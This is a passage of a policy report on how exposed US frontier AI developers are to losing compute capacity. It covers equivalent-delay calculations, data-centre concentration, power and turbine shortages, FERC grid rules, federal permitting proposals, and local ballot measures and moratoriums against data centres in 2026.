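This calculation includes all the world's chips, even the Chinese ones, which American developers could not use. Without the Chinese chips, the loss is 18 out of 90, or 20%, and the delay is 2.9 months. If only American companies' own foreign capacity counts, the loss is about 11% and the delay is a month and a half.

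The same formula shows how much risk the Diffusion Rule would have allowed:

| Share of capacity lost | Example | Delay if capacity doubles every 9 months | Delay if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | The rule's limit for one unlisted country | 0.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 11% | American companies' estimated foreign share | 1.5 months | 3.1 months |
| 18% | Everything outside the United States and China | 2.6 months | 5.2 months |
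| 25% | The rule's limit for all unlisted countries | 3.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 50% | The rule's limit for all foreign countries | 9 months | 18 months |

A US company could have obeyed the 50% floor and still lost nine months of growth. The 7% limit restricted potential losses much more tightly, since losing the capacity in any one unlisted country would have set the company back by less than a month.

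The same test applies to OpenAI's plans in the UAE. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, due in early 2028, would be about 8% of that 12 GW. Losing it would set OpenAI back by a little over a month.

These results rest on three assumptions, one of which is that growth continues. If the doubling time rises to 18 months, every delay doubles. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and that it already consumes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading it. Epoch AI also warns that rapid growth is not guaranteed after that.

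Recovery also depends on a continued supply of chips and on having sites that can run them. The formula assumes that the surviving fleet grows by the same percentage as before. If chip factories are unharmed and companies redirect every chip meant for abroad to the United States, recovery from an 18% loss takes only 2.1 months (9 × log₂ 1.18). It takes longer if American sites lack the power to run the redirected chips. If the same crisis also stopped chip exports from Taiwan, the fleet would hardly grow, and the formula would no longer apply.

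The third assumption, that any chip can replace any other, is the weakest of the three because chips differ in software, location and owner.

The formula also works in reverse. If M is the longest acceptable delay, the largest share of capacity that can be at risk is:

x = 1 − 2^(−M/d)

A delay limit of three months allows a foreign share of up to 21% when capacity doubles every nine months and 11% when it doubles every 18. American companies' estimated foreign share of 11% would be well below the first limit and right at the second. Unlike a fixed share, a delay standard therefore tightens automatically as growth slows. This makes it the best of the four standards for setting the goal, and the capacity condition then determines what the goal requires.

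### Whether the chips are in the right place

A country could meet the capacity condition and still be unable to start a large run because its chips are scattered among hundreds of buildings. It therefore also needs at least one cluster, or one group of sites with fast links between them, that is large enough for the run and that a single developer can use.

Each of the five largest American sites passes the test on its own for a run the size of Grok 4's. For a run ten times larger, a developer would have to link two sites. OpenAI could link Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, for example. The test may become harder, because the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold. If both trends continued, developers would depend more and more on linked sites.

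Losing the overseas clusters hardly affects these results, because the largest sites are all in the United States. Losing a large site in Tennessee or Texas to a fire, storm or power failure could affect them more.

The largest site, Colossus 2, holds about 4% of the capacity that the United States is on course to have at the end of 2026. Losing it would be equivalent to a delay of about two weeks for the country as a whole. The site test would still give the same results, because four other sites could each hold the smaller run and OpenAI's two linked sites could hold the larger one. Losing Abilene would be worse, because OpenAI would have only Atlanta left among the five sites and would need a competitor's site for the larger run.

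Individual companies are much more exposed. About 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents were on Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was about 42% of its estimated total, so losing the campus would have set Anthropic back by seven months. SpaceXAI had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites in Memphis, out of a total of 600,000 to 700,000. Losing both would have set it back by 20 to 32 months. Anthropic has since signed contracts for more capacity with several suppliers, so the share of its capacity in Indiana has probably fallen.

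For these two companies, a disaster at home would have been far worse than losing all capacity outside the United States and China, which would cause an average delay of 2.6 months. If companies brought computing back from abroad and put it in one or two giant campuses, domestic capacity would rise, but the loss of a single site would do more harm.

Electricity grid operators commonly hold enough reserve to cover the loss of their largest power station. Under the same rule, the United States would need a reserve of about 4%, enough to replace Colossus 2. The rule would not work for a company whose chips were as concentrated as Anthropic's were in 2025. Anthropic would have needed 72% more capacity than its work required, and spreading its chips over more sites would have been much cheaper.

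### Whether present capacity is already enough

According to figures for the end of 2025, the United States had enough chips to make up for losing every overseas cluster. Without those clusters, the five leading developers would have needed 5.8 to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at home, and the country had about 11.5 million running. The developers were already using about 5.4 million of these, so they would have had to obtain 6% to 11% of the remaining 6.1 million or cut their own domestic inference by 14% to 22%.

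Many of the chips used for inference are in smaller data centres unsuitable for pre-training. A developer could move its experiments to those data centres to free its large clusters for pre-training, but obtaining the chips would be harder than moving the experiments.

Most of the chips are under contract. If a cloud company has promised its chips to a bank or a hospital group for three years, it would have to pay the customer to leave or wait for the contract to end before giving them to an AI developer, unless the government had the legal power to step in. Few chips appear to be free. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

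Anthropic's deal for the Colossus sites shows that a developer can obtain large amounts of computing capacity from another company, even a competitor. The yearly rent could exceed everything Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, and may include a large premium. The deal also depended on SpaceXAI being willing to give up use of the chips. If several developers lost capacity at once, they would all bid for the same machines, and a competitor that still had its own clusters would gain from refusing to sell.

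National averages also hide how unevenly a loss could fall. Suppose three developers have 100 units of capacity between them, 20 of which are abroad:

| Developer | Units at home | Units abroad | Share lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | None | None |
| B | 30 | 5 | 14% | 2.0 months |
| C | 10 | 15 | 60% | 11.9 months |
| All three | 80 | 20 | 20% | 2.9 months |

The average delay is less than three months, but developer C falls a year behind. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the policy. If the United States only wants someone to keep training frontier models, developers A and B are enough. If it wants several strong developers, either for competition or in case one fails, each company has to pass the test separately. A company that concentrates its capacity abroad risks a long delay for its own commercial reasons, and it is not obvious that the public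 should pay to protect it.

Foreign competitors would keep growing during any delay, but China is too far behind in computing capacity for this to matter much. American companies run about eight times as much capacity as China has, and would still have about seven times as much if they lost all their capacity abroad. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to interruptions in chip supply as the United States, so a wider crisis around Taiwan would probably hurt China more.

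The gap between the models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI describes freely available models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". If American developers are only several months ahead, a delay of 2.6 months would use up a good part of their lead. The longest acceptable delay therefore depends on the size of that lead, and a government that adopted a three-month limit would have to review it whenever the lead changed.

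## Power, equipment and building time

The equivalent delay assumes that American developers can keep opening data centres at their usual pace. They can put up a building in about two years, and they receive chips soon after ordering them. Getting electricity often takes longer, and the wait for it now largely determines where companies build.

### From approval to running chips

A large data centre needs a power supply, a building with cooling, and chips. Developers work on these in parallel, so the total depends on the slowest one:

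time to power = longest of (power supply, equipment, building) + installation of the first chips

Getting a power supply starts with a study by the regional grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network. Its engineers use simulations to check whether existing lines and power stations can meet the extra demand and what upgrades it would require. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), the process takes about two years in PJM, the largest of these regions, which includes the data centres of northern Virginia.

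A site of several hundred megawatts also needs its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage of long-distance lines to a level the building can use. National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* cites a mid-2025 survey by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, in which delivery took an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. The supply of power transformers fell about 30% short of American demand that year. One constraint is that only one company makes the special steel for transformer cores in the United States.

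A developer who waited for a two-year study before ordering a transformer would receive it after about four and a half years. Ordering on the first day cuts the wait to about two and a half years, but leaves the developer with an expensive custom-made machine if the grid operator rejects the site. Some companies accept this kind of risk. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

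The wait is longest in regions with too little generating capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that new American power projects of more than 20 MW waited a median of 30 months in 2024 for approval to connect. They then took another 35 months to start commercial operation, up from 11 months in 2007. The head of the equipment maker Hitachi Energy told Mint (*Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom*) that companies can build a data centre in one to three years, while the generation and transmission needed to power it can take around a decade.

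Developers construct the building during these waits. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, including installation of the cooling system, which must be in place before the servers start. Chips normally arrive last, because servers and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost and developers avoid taking delivery of them before they have power. Start-up is gradual. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100 MW site takes a year to go from its first running chips to full capacity.

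### Carnegie's estimate of what a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips in each of ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country, they add up twelve years of revenue, subtract the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and tax, and then add a value for the business at the end, set at eight times its average yearly operating earnings. They discount money that comes in later by about 6% a year after inflation.

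They assume that an hour on one GB200 chip earns $10 at first and less as newer chips appear, that the chips are busy 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. The American site is then worth about $10 billion and earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full. The monthly figure is plausible because, at 196 kilowatts per rack, 100 MW supports about 510 racks with 36,700 chips, which would earn about $188 million a month on these assumptions.

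The countries differ most in time to power. The estimates, which are roughly medians, are 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Most other countries fall between two and three years.

The American figure is based on 23 data centres in Epoch AI's database, three of which had no start date. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators took an average of 13 months to start running, and those that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown and the database may over-represent unusually large and fast projects. The average of the two adjusted figures is 24 months.

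They then changed one condition at a time for the American site:

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Eighteen-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Price of on-site turbines doubles | $168 million |
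| Price of natural gas for on-site turbines doubles | $20 million |

By this estimate, a company should be willing to pay double the normal electricity price to open a year earlier. The United States ranks second among the countries compared, after the UAE, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. If the wait for power in the United States grew by a year, companies would have a strong commercial reason to build abroad.

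A one-year delay costs $550 million, as rounded in the paper's text, mostly because the money arrives later. Moving a $10 billion project back by a year at a 6% discount rate lowers its value by 1 − 1/1.06, or 5.7%, which is about $570 million. The cost of a delay therefore depends on how much the site is worth. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that 5% more revenue raises the value by about 8.5%. If the same ratio holds for a fall, 20% less revenue would lower the value by about a third, and a one-year delay would cost about $360 million. Doubling electricity prices would then cost more than the delay. Their main finding, that speed matters most, holds only while customers keep paying high prices for chips.

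Some of the model's other limits matter more for frontier training:

- A site of 100 MW is too small for it. With the racks above, it holds about 92,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half of what a run the size of Grok 4's needs.
- The clock starts when a company announces a project or breaks ground, so it leaves out the search for land and most of the early permits.
- The model counts only cash, and so misses what a developer loses when its research slows down.
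- It discounts by whole years, which distorts short delays. This is why a one-year delay costs much less than twice a six-month one.

The American timelines are given with moderate to high confidence, and the others with less. The UAE's 22-month estimate also excludes the effects of the war. If the war adds six months, makes construction 10% more expensive (apart from the computing equipment) and raises insurance costs, the Emirati site is worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a longer war, with a year's delay, the gap grows to 7.8%.

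### Power plants at the data centre

The faster American projects mostly generate their own power on site, or "behind the meter". Developers of about 30% of planned data centres in the United States expect to do this, according to an analysis by the energy research firm Cleanview that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Most operators see on-site power as a temporary measure until the grid connection is ready, because power from a small private plant usually costs more and the site needs spare generators or batteries in case a unit fails.

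Most of these plants burn natural gas in turbines or piston engines. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 MW of turbines, and Meta plans 400 MW of on-site generation in Ohio. Fuel has little effect on the economics, as the table shows, but the emissions are large. A gas plant that Google is building for a data centre in Texas could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Gas plants also emit nitrogen oxides, which harm people living nearby.

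Developers now have to wait for gas turbines too. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that units of about 50 MW or more take two to three years or longer. In The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute puts the wait at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. He also says average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. According to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026), worldwide orders stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 GW. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open.

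An on-site power project can be finished in 18 months only with small turbines, used turbines or turbines ordered earlier. This works for a few hundred megawatts but is much harder for a campus of several gigawatts, and few contractors have built private power plants of that size.

Fuel cells, which usually run on natural gas, produce electricity through a chemical reaction rather than by burning the fuel. They emit less than turbines, and developers can often install them sooner, but high costs have kept them rare.

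Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and emit nothing while running. Manufacturers can deliver panels quickly, but the site needs a lot of land. Where panels average a quarter of their peak output, a constant 100 MW requires at least 400 MW of panels, plus batteries for the night. A solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits for the land were the main bottleneck. Meta's data centres in Mesa, Arizona, draw on 300 MW of solar farms and batteries next door.

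Generating power on site does not avoid the shortage of electrical equipment. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that private plants need many of the same scarce components as the grid, often from the same few suppliers. In its illustrative scenarios, supply disruptions cut the capacity available through the grid in 2030 by 7% to 31%, and battery shortages cut on-site capacity by about 8%. Some of the equipment comes from abroad, so expanding even a fully domestic fleet of chips would depend partly on imports.

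### Connecting sooner by using less at peak hours

Grid operators plan for the few hours each year when demand is highest, so most of the time their networks have spare capacity. A flexible connection lets a data centre use this capacity before all the grid upgrades are finished, in return for cutting its consumption when the grid is short of power. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centres if these reduced their demand 1% of the time.

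The 100 MW site in Carnegie's model would lose about $24 million in revenue if it shut down completely for 1 per cent of a year, or about 88 hours. Seven years of such shutdowns would cost $168 million, less than a third of the cost of opening a year late.

Training tolerates these interruptions fairly well. Suppose a site has to shut down for 22 four-hour blocks, all during one 100-day run. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes and a ten-minute restart, as at Meta, the run would finish at most 4.3 days late. A few minutes' warning would let the developer save a checkpoint first and lose less work. Reinforcement learning attempts, which run on separate groups of chips, are even easier to interrupt.

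Synchronous training across several sites is more fragile than training at one, because a power cut at any site can stall them all. Developers who link sites in different grid regions to get enough chips will also face more interruptions, since each region has its own peaks in demand.

Inference is harder to pause than training because customers are waiting for answers. Batteries can cover a brief cut in power, and a company with data centres in several regions can send requests elsewhere if it has spare chips there. A developer that lost its overseas clusters would have fewer places to send requests, so it would do better to use the flexible connections for training and keep the uninterrupted ones for its customers.

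### The new connection rules

The federal government began working on connection rules for data centres in October 2025, when the Energy Department asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to consider reforms for customers using more than 20 MW (POWER magazine, *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules*, 2026).

FERC started with PJM, which it ordered in December 2025 to offer three new kinds of service to data centres next to power stations. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes the first as a temporary service that lets the site draw whatever power the grid can spare until the upgrades are complete. The second guarantees power up to a contracted amount and forbids drawing more. The third has no such guarantee. According to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026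 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding* (2026), FERC also approved a fast track in January 2026 for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the central United States.

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators, including PJM and SPP, to justify or change their rules for large customers. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that this fell short of what the Trump administration wanted. FERC left the design of the rules to the regions, and siting and retail service to the states.

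That division of powers has already caused delay. PJM had proposed to cut power to large customers that did not bring matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators have since filed new proposals, which Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares:

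- PJM would study new customers and new power stations together, in one year instead of two. Customers on its flexible services would have to show that they can cut their use within five minutes. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service.
- SPP would pair its existing temporary service, which lasts up to seven years, with a new one that cuts a site to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices often go higher than that, so the new service would suit only work that can stop frequently.
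- New England would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply with them.
- New York would offer guaranteed service, interruptible service and a third tier for sites that take nothing from the grid.
- California would add a temporary flexible connection, and the Midwestern operator, MISO, would make large customers sign standard contracts to cover the cost of upgrades.

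None of this will help soon, because PJM expects to open the first application window for its faster process in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. The first yearly cycle would therefore end in late 2028. Faster studies also do not add generating capacity. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* reports that PJM's July auction for 2028–29 generating capacity fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. PJM planned a special purchase to fill the gap, but FERC suspended it until the end of February 2027.

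Texas has its own grid, run by an operator called ERCOT, which is not among the six. Texas was one of the fastest places to connect until August, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects. ERCOT then stopped approving the start-up of data centres of 75 MW or more. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that this pause had ended, although the state had resumed issuing environmental permits. Carnegie's 24-month estimate dates from June, so it does not account for the pause.

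### Announced and running capacity

Announced projects are a poor guide to future capacity. As of August, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had more than 1,800 connection requests in its queue, totalling over 474 GW. That is more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. By comparison, the 99 data centres on Epoch AI's list, many of them outside Texas, need 20.4 GW in total.

Much of the queue will disappear. In September ERCOT conditionally placed only 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the first group study. Developers often file the same project in several places to see which connection comes first, and a Texas law passed in 2025 requires them to disclose duplicates within the state. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of requests when they have to pay.

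Running capacity grows much more slowly, even in the best cases. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, OpenAI powered up a first phase of 147 MW after 13 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI estimate of 16 months from the start of construction to operation, though that estimate may use a later milestone. Gas turbines at the site supplied part of its initial power, and the developers got the first permit for them within two weeks.

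The rest of the campus took longer. The first chips arrived in June 2025. According to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings were complete. That comes to 618 MW by Epoch AI's conversion. Epoch AI believes the last two started operating around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed it. By that estimate, the site went from its first chips to 824 MW in about 17 months, an average of 48 MW a month.

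Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached nearly 500 MW within 18 months. Both companies had very large budgets and favourable local rules, and both started before the turbine shortage became as severe as it is now. A project that starts now is likely to be slower.

### Replacing a lost gigawatt

Suppose an American developer loses an overseas cluster with 1 GW of IT power capacity, the planned size of Stargate UAE. Replacing it at home with GB200 racks would take about 500,000 chips, equivalent to 1.24 million H100s, and about 1.35 GW of electricity, including cooling and other overhead.

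A developer starting from nothing has no site, grid connection or turbines on order. The table combines Carnegie's times to first operation with two ways of expanding. The developer either builds one campus at Abilene's pace, which takes 21 months to reach a gigawatt, or builds ten 100 MW sites at once, each with a start-up year. In the last row, the developer already has a finished site with power and cooling and lacks only chips.

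| Starting point | First chips running | Full gigawatt running |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; ten sites with on-site power | 18 months | 30 months |
| Nothing; one campus with on-site power | 18 months | 39 months |
| Nothing; one campus that waits for the grid | 30 months | 51 months |
| Powered site waiting | 3–6 months | 6–12 months |

The first three rows could easily be too optimistic. If a campus needed large new turbines and they took five years to arrive, the developer would have no power in the first 60 months. The ten smaller sites would open sooner but would need fast links between them to share a large pre-training run.

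The figures for the waiting site are also estimates, based on the one or two quarters that chips usually take to go from sale to operation. The developer would also have to obtain 1.24 million H100-equivalents, which is 15% of quarterly world sales at the 2026 rate. If delivery took one quarter and installing the last chips took another, the cluster would be complete in six months. If each step took two quarters, it would take a year. Chips that the developer had already ordered for a foreign site could arrive sooner.

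A powered site would therefore save roughly two to three and a half years. Keeping it empty ties up about a fifth of the capital cost of a complete data centre, since computing equipment accounts for the rest. But at Carnegie's revenue figures, a one-gigawatt site filled with computing equipment earns about $2 billion a month, so developers are unlikely to hold one empty for an emergency unless somebody pays them to.

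These times are much longer than the equivalent delay for losing Stargate UAE, which was a little over a month of OpenAI's growth. They apply to a new site started on the day of the loss, whereas a growing company recovers by filling sites it already has under construction. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 alone should add about 1.2 GW by 2028. But Anthropic and SpaceXAI need that capacity for their own growth, and a competitor that had lost a cluster abroad would have to outbid them for it.

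## Permits, federal land and local consent

Carnegie's estimates of time to power leave out most of the early permits that a developer replacing a lost cluster at home would need. Many of the officials who grant these permits answer to local voters, who turned against data centres in 2026.

### Who can stop a data centre

A data centre, its power plant and the power line between them each need separate permits. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a set of policy proposals, divides these into land use and environmental permits at the local, state and federal levels. Developers generally need all of them before construction begins, so a single refusal can stop a project.

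| Who decides | What they can block | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| City councils and county zoning boards | Use of the land | Little on private land, but it can offer federal land |
| State environmental agencies | Air permits for gas turbines, and in some states use of water | Help states decide faster and change federal standards |
| State utility commissions | Power lines and local electricity service | Approve some lines itself |
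| Federal agencies | Building on wetlands, harm to endangered species, use of federal land | Speed up its own reviews and grant some exemptions |
| Courts | Approvals that broke the law | Change its own rules, or ask Congress to change the law |

Using federal land is the federal government's main way to avoid local zoning. According to Anthropic, a project there needs no state or local land use permit. It still needs an air permit, which state authorities usually issue, and a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). This law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. It sets no limits on pollution, but a review can take years, and opponents can sue if they think an agency left something out. In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide how much a review must cover.

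The Energy Department can become a partner in a power line project and approve the route in place of state regulators. It can also order temporary grid connections in an emergency, though it must renew the order every 90 days. Anthropic presents compulsory connections as a last resort.

State law can protect developers as well as stop them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that a project with final approval may have "vested rights", which let it go ahead even if voters later ban data centres. A project still waiting for its zoning decision is much more vulnerable to such a ban.

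### Special compute zones

The Institute for Progress, or IFP, made the most ambitious proposal for speeding up construction in early 2025. It wanted the federal government to create "special compute zones" where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 GW. A zone would work as follows:

1. A federal coordinator reviews public land, old coal plants and nuclear sites, and picks places with room for a cluster and its power supply.
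2. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies for national defence, to move the zone's orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue.
3. The government lends money for new kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal wells.
4. Agencies exempt low-impact steps, such as design work and buying materials, from full environmental review, so that loans can pay for them early.

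In return, companies would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign intelligence services. IFP suggests starting with existing standards, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors and the government's requirements for cloud services that hold highly sensitive data. Federal agencies would help by screening staff, tracking shipments of equipment and attacking the sites' defences to find weaknesses. IFP argues that developers underinvest in security because any firm that spends enough on it risks falling behind its competitors. Making faster power conditional on better security would remove that disadvantage.

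The legal basis for overriding local zoning is uncertain. One part of the Defense Production Act lets the president lend money "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and IFP argues that this might let the federal government override local zoning. IFP acknowledges that projects under the Act have so far gone through NEPA reviews. A county that lost control of its land this way would almost certainly sue, and the delay could offset much of the time saved.

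Priority orders that move a zone's turbines to the front of a five-year queue also make other buyers wait longer, including utilities that need turbines to keep up with ordinary demand. Total supply grows only if manufacturers build more factories.

Private companies have since come closer to IFP's target without any zones. IFP estimated that a 5 GW cluster was about 50 times the size of the largest cluster in early 2025. It would be about four times the size of Colossus 2 today.

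### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's July 2025 plan relied less on emergency powers. The company expected a single training run to need a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It also expected American developers to need a total of 20 to 25 GW for frontier training by 2028. The 5 GW forecast now looks high for a single site, since Epoch AI expects the largest site that year to have about 2.3 GW of IT power.

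The Defense and Energy Departments would lease land for data centres in the western states, near public land where developers could build solar or geothermal plants. The government has already studied how solar farms would affect more than 30 million acres there, and agencies could reuse that work.

The plan also called for agencies to study the general environmental effects of AI data centres once for the whole country, before anyone had chosen a site. Each later project could rely on that study and add only what was particular to its location. A separate nationwide permit would cover building on wetlands. Anthropic aimed to have all the reviews finished by June 2026 and the first data centres by early 2028.

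A national review would save time only on federal decisions. It could not make a county rezone farmland or a state approve a gas plant. Anthropic proposes building on federal land, but sites with enough power, few neighbours and no endangered species are limited. Power lines that leave federal land may still need state approval. Anthropic would benefit commercially from faster permits, although its account of the obstacles largely matches IFP's.

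### The orders of 2025 and the federal sites

President Biden signed an executive order in January 2025, just before leaving office, that opened federal land to AI data centres. Developers had to match their demand with new clean power and meet security requirements. IFP criticised the order for ruling out gas, which it considered unavoidable in the short term, and for doing too little about permits.

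Soon afterwards, President Trump started to simplify NEPA reviews with an order on energy. In July 2025 he revoked Biden's order and issued his own, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand, and their power plants and lines. Trump told agencies to find more exemptions from environmental review and to offer suitable federal land, and he dropped the clean power requirement.

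The Energy Department then selected four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. All four have a long history of nuclear work, so they have land under federal control and staff used to tight security. The military also has land to offer. In 2024 the Navy completed an environmental study for a data centre at its Lemoore air station in California, and Anthropic suggested using that study as a model.

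So far, frontier training does not depend on any of these places. None of them is among the five largest AI data centres running in the United States, or among the five that Epoch AI expects to be the largest by 2028. Timing alone could explain this. If a developer started work on a federal site in early 2026 and built at the pace Carnegie considers typical for the United States, its first chips would be running in early 2028.

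Congress may go further than the orders. In November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines, and make data centres pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the wider grid. The bill now goes to the House. It addresses energy projects, so a town could still refuse the data centre itself.

### Polls and ballot measures

About three-quarters of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections opposed a new data centre in their community, according to the AP Voter Poll. Florida television station WFTV, which carried the Associated Press report, also cites a summer survey in which about 6 in 10 Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted to limit the number of new data centres.

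Other polls found less opposition, partly because they asked different questions. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* dates from late November. Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about data centres within three miles of people's homes and found half of Americans opposed in October, up from 28% in January. Developers cannot avoid opposition by moving to the countryside. In the states covered by CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), majorities of urban, suburban and rural voters were opposed.

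On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. For the year up to 4 November, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia counted 47 measures, with voters favouring limits in 46 (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

These counts overstate how uniform opinion is. Ballotpedia (2026) treats the rejection of a measure that would have helped data centres as a vote for limits, even if the rejection creates no new restriction. Most of the votes were also held in places where there was already a dispute, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 21 of the 41 in Ohio.

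The measures vary widely. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 MW. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI and Oracle are involved in a $15 billion campus, voters gave themselves a veto over future tax incentives of $10 million or more (Washington Examiner, *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide*, 2026).

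A 25 MW limit affects training much more than inference. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, a site of that size could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need eight such sites with fast links between them. A single site could serve many customers, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for projects of 20 to 30 MW.

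### Moratoriums and the Texas pause

Councils and county boards have also acted without a ballot. Tom's Hardware counts more than 300 local bans, while Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) counts more than 500 places with bans or moratoriums (temporary halts). The board of Loudoun County, in northern Virginia's data centre district, voted in September to pause new applications. Officials who resist this pressure can lose their jobs. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) lists recall elections that grew out of data centre disputes.

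States have been more cautious. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Campaigners in Ohio failed to get a statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW onto the 2026 ballot, though they may try again. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

The Texas pause matters more because it affects more projects. After Governor Greg Abbott ordered his audit on 3 August, ERCOT suspended its first group study of large customers and its approvals for large data centres to start up. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

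A Texas audit covers up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Developers must disclose their expected use of power and water, their cooling technology, noise, traffic, subsidies and owners (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*).

The environmental regulator had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had gathered the information on community impacts. The grid pause apparently continued. National Law Review expects ERCOT to file its findings by 10 December and the state's utility commission to discuss them on 17 December. By then the pause will have lasted four and a half months. On Carnegie's estimates, a delay of that length costs a finished 100 MW site $178 million to $353 million.

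Some capacity may have opened in the meantime. If the last two buildings at Stargate Abilene started up around 1 November, they may have received approval before August or run on the site's own turbines.

Texas's next governor may be stricter than Abbott. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated him in November, campaigned for a moratorium on new data centres, and Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, also supports one (Betz 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

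### What residents fear, and the evidence

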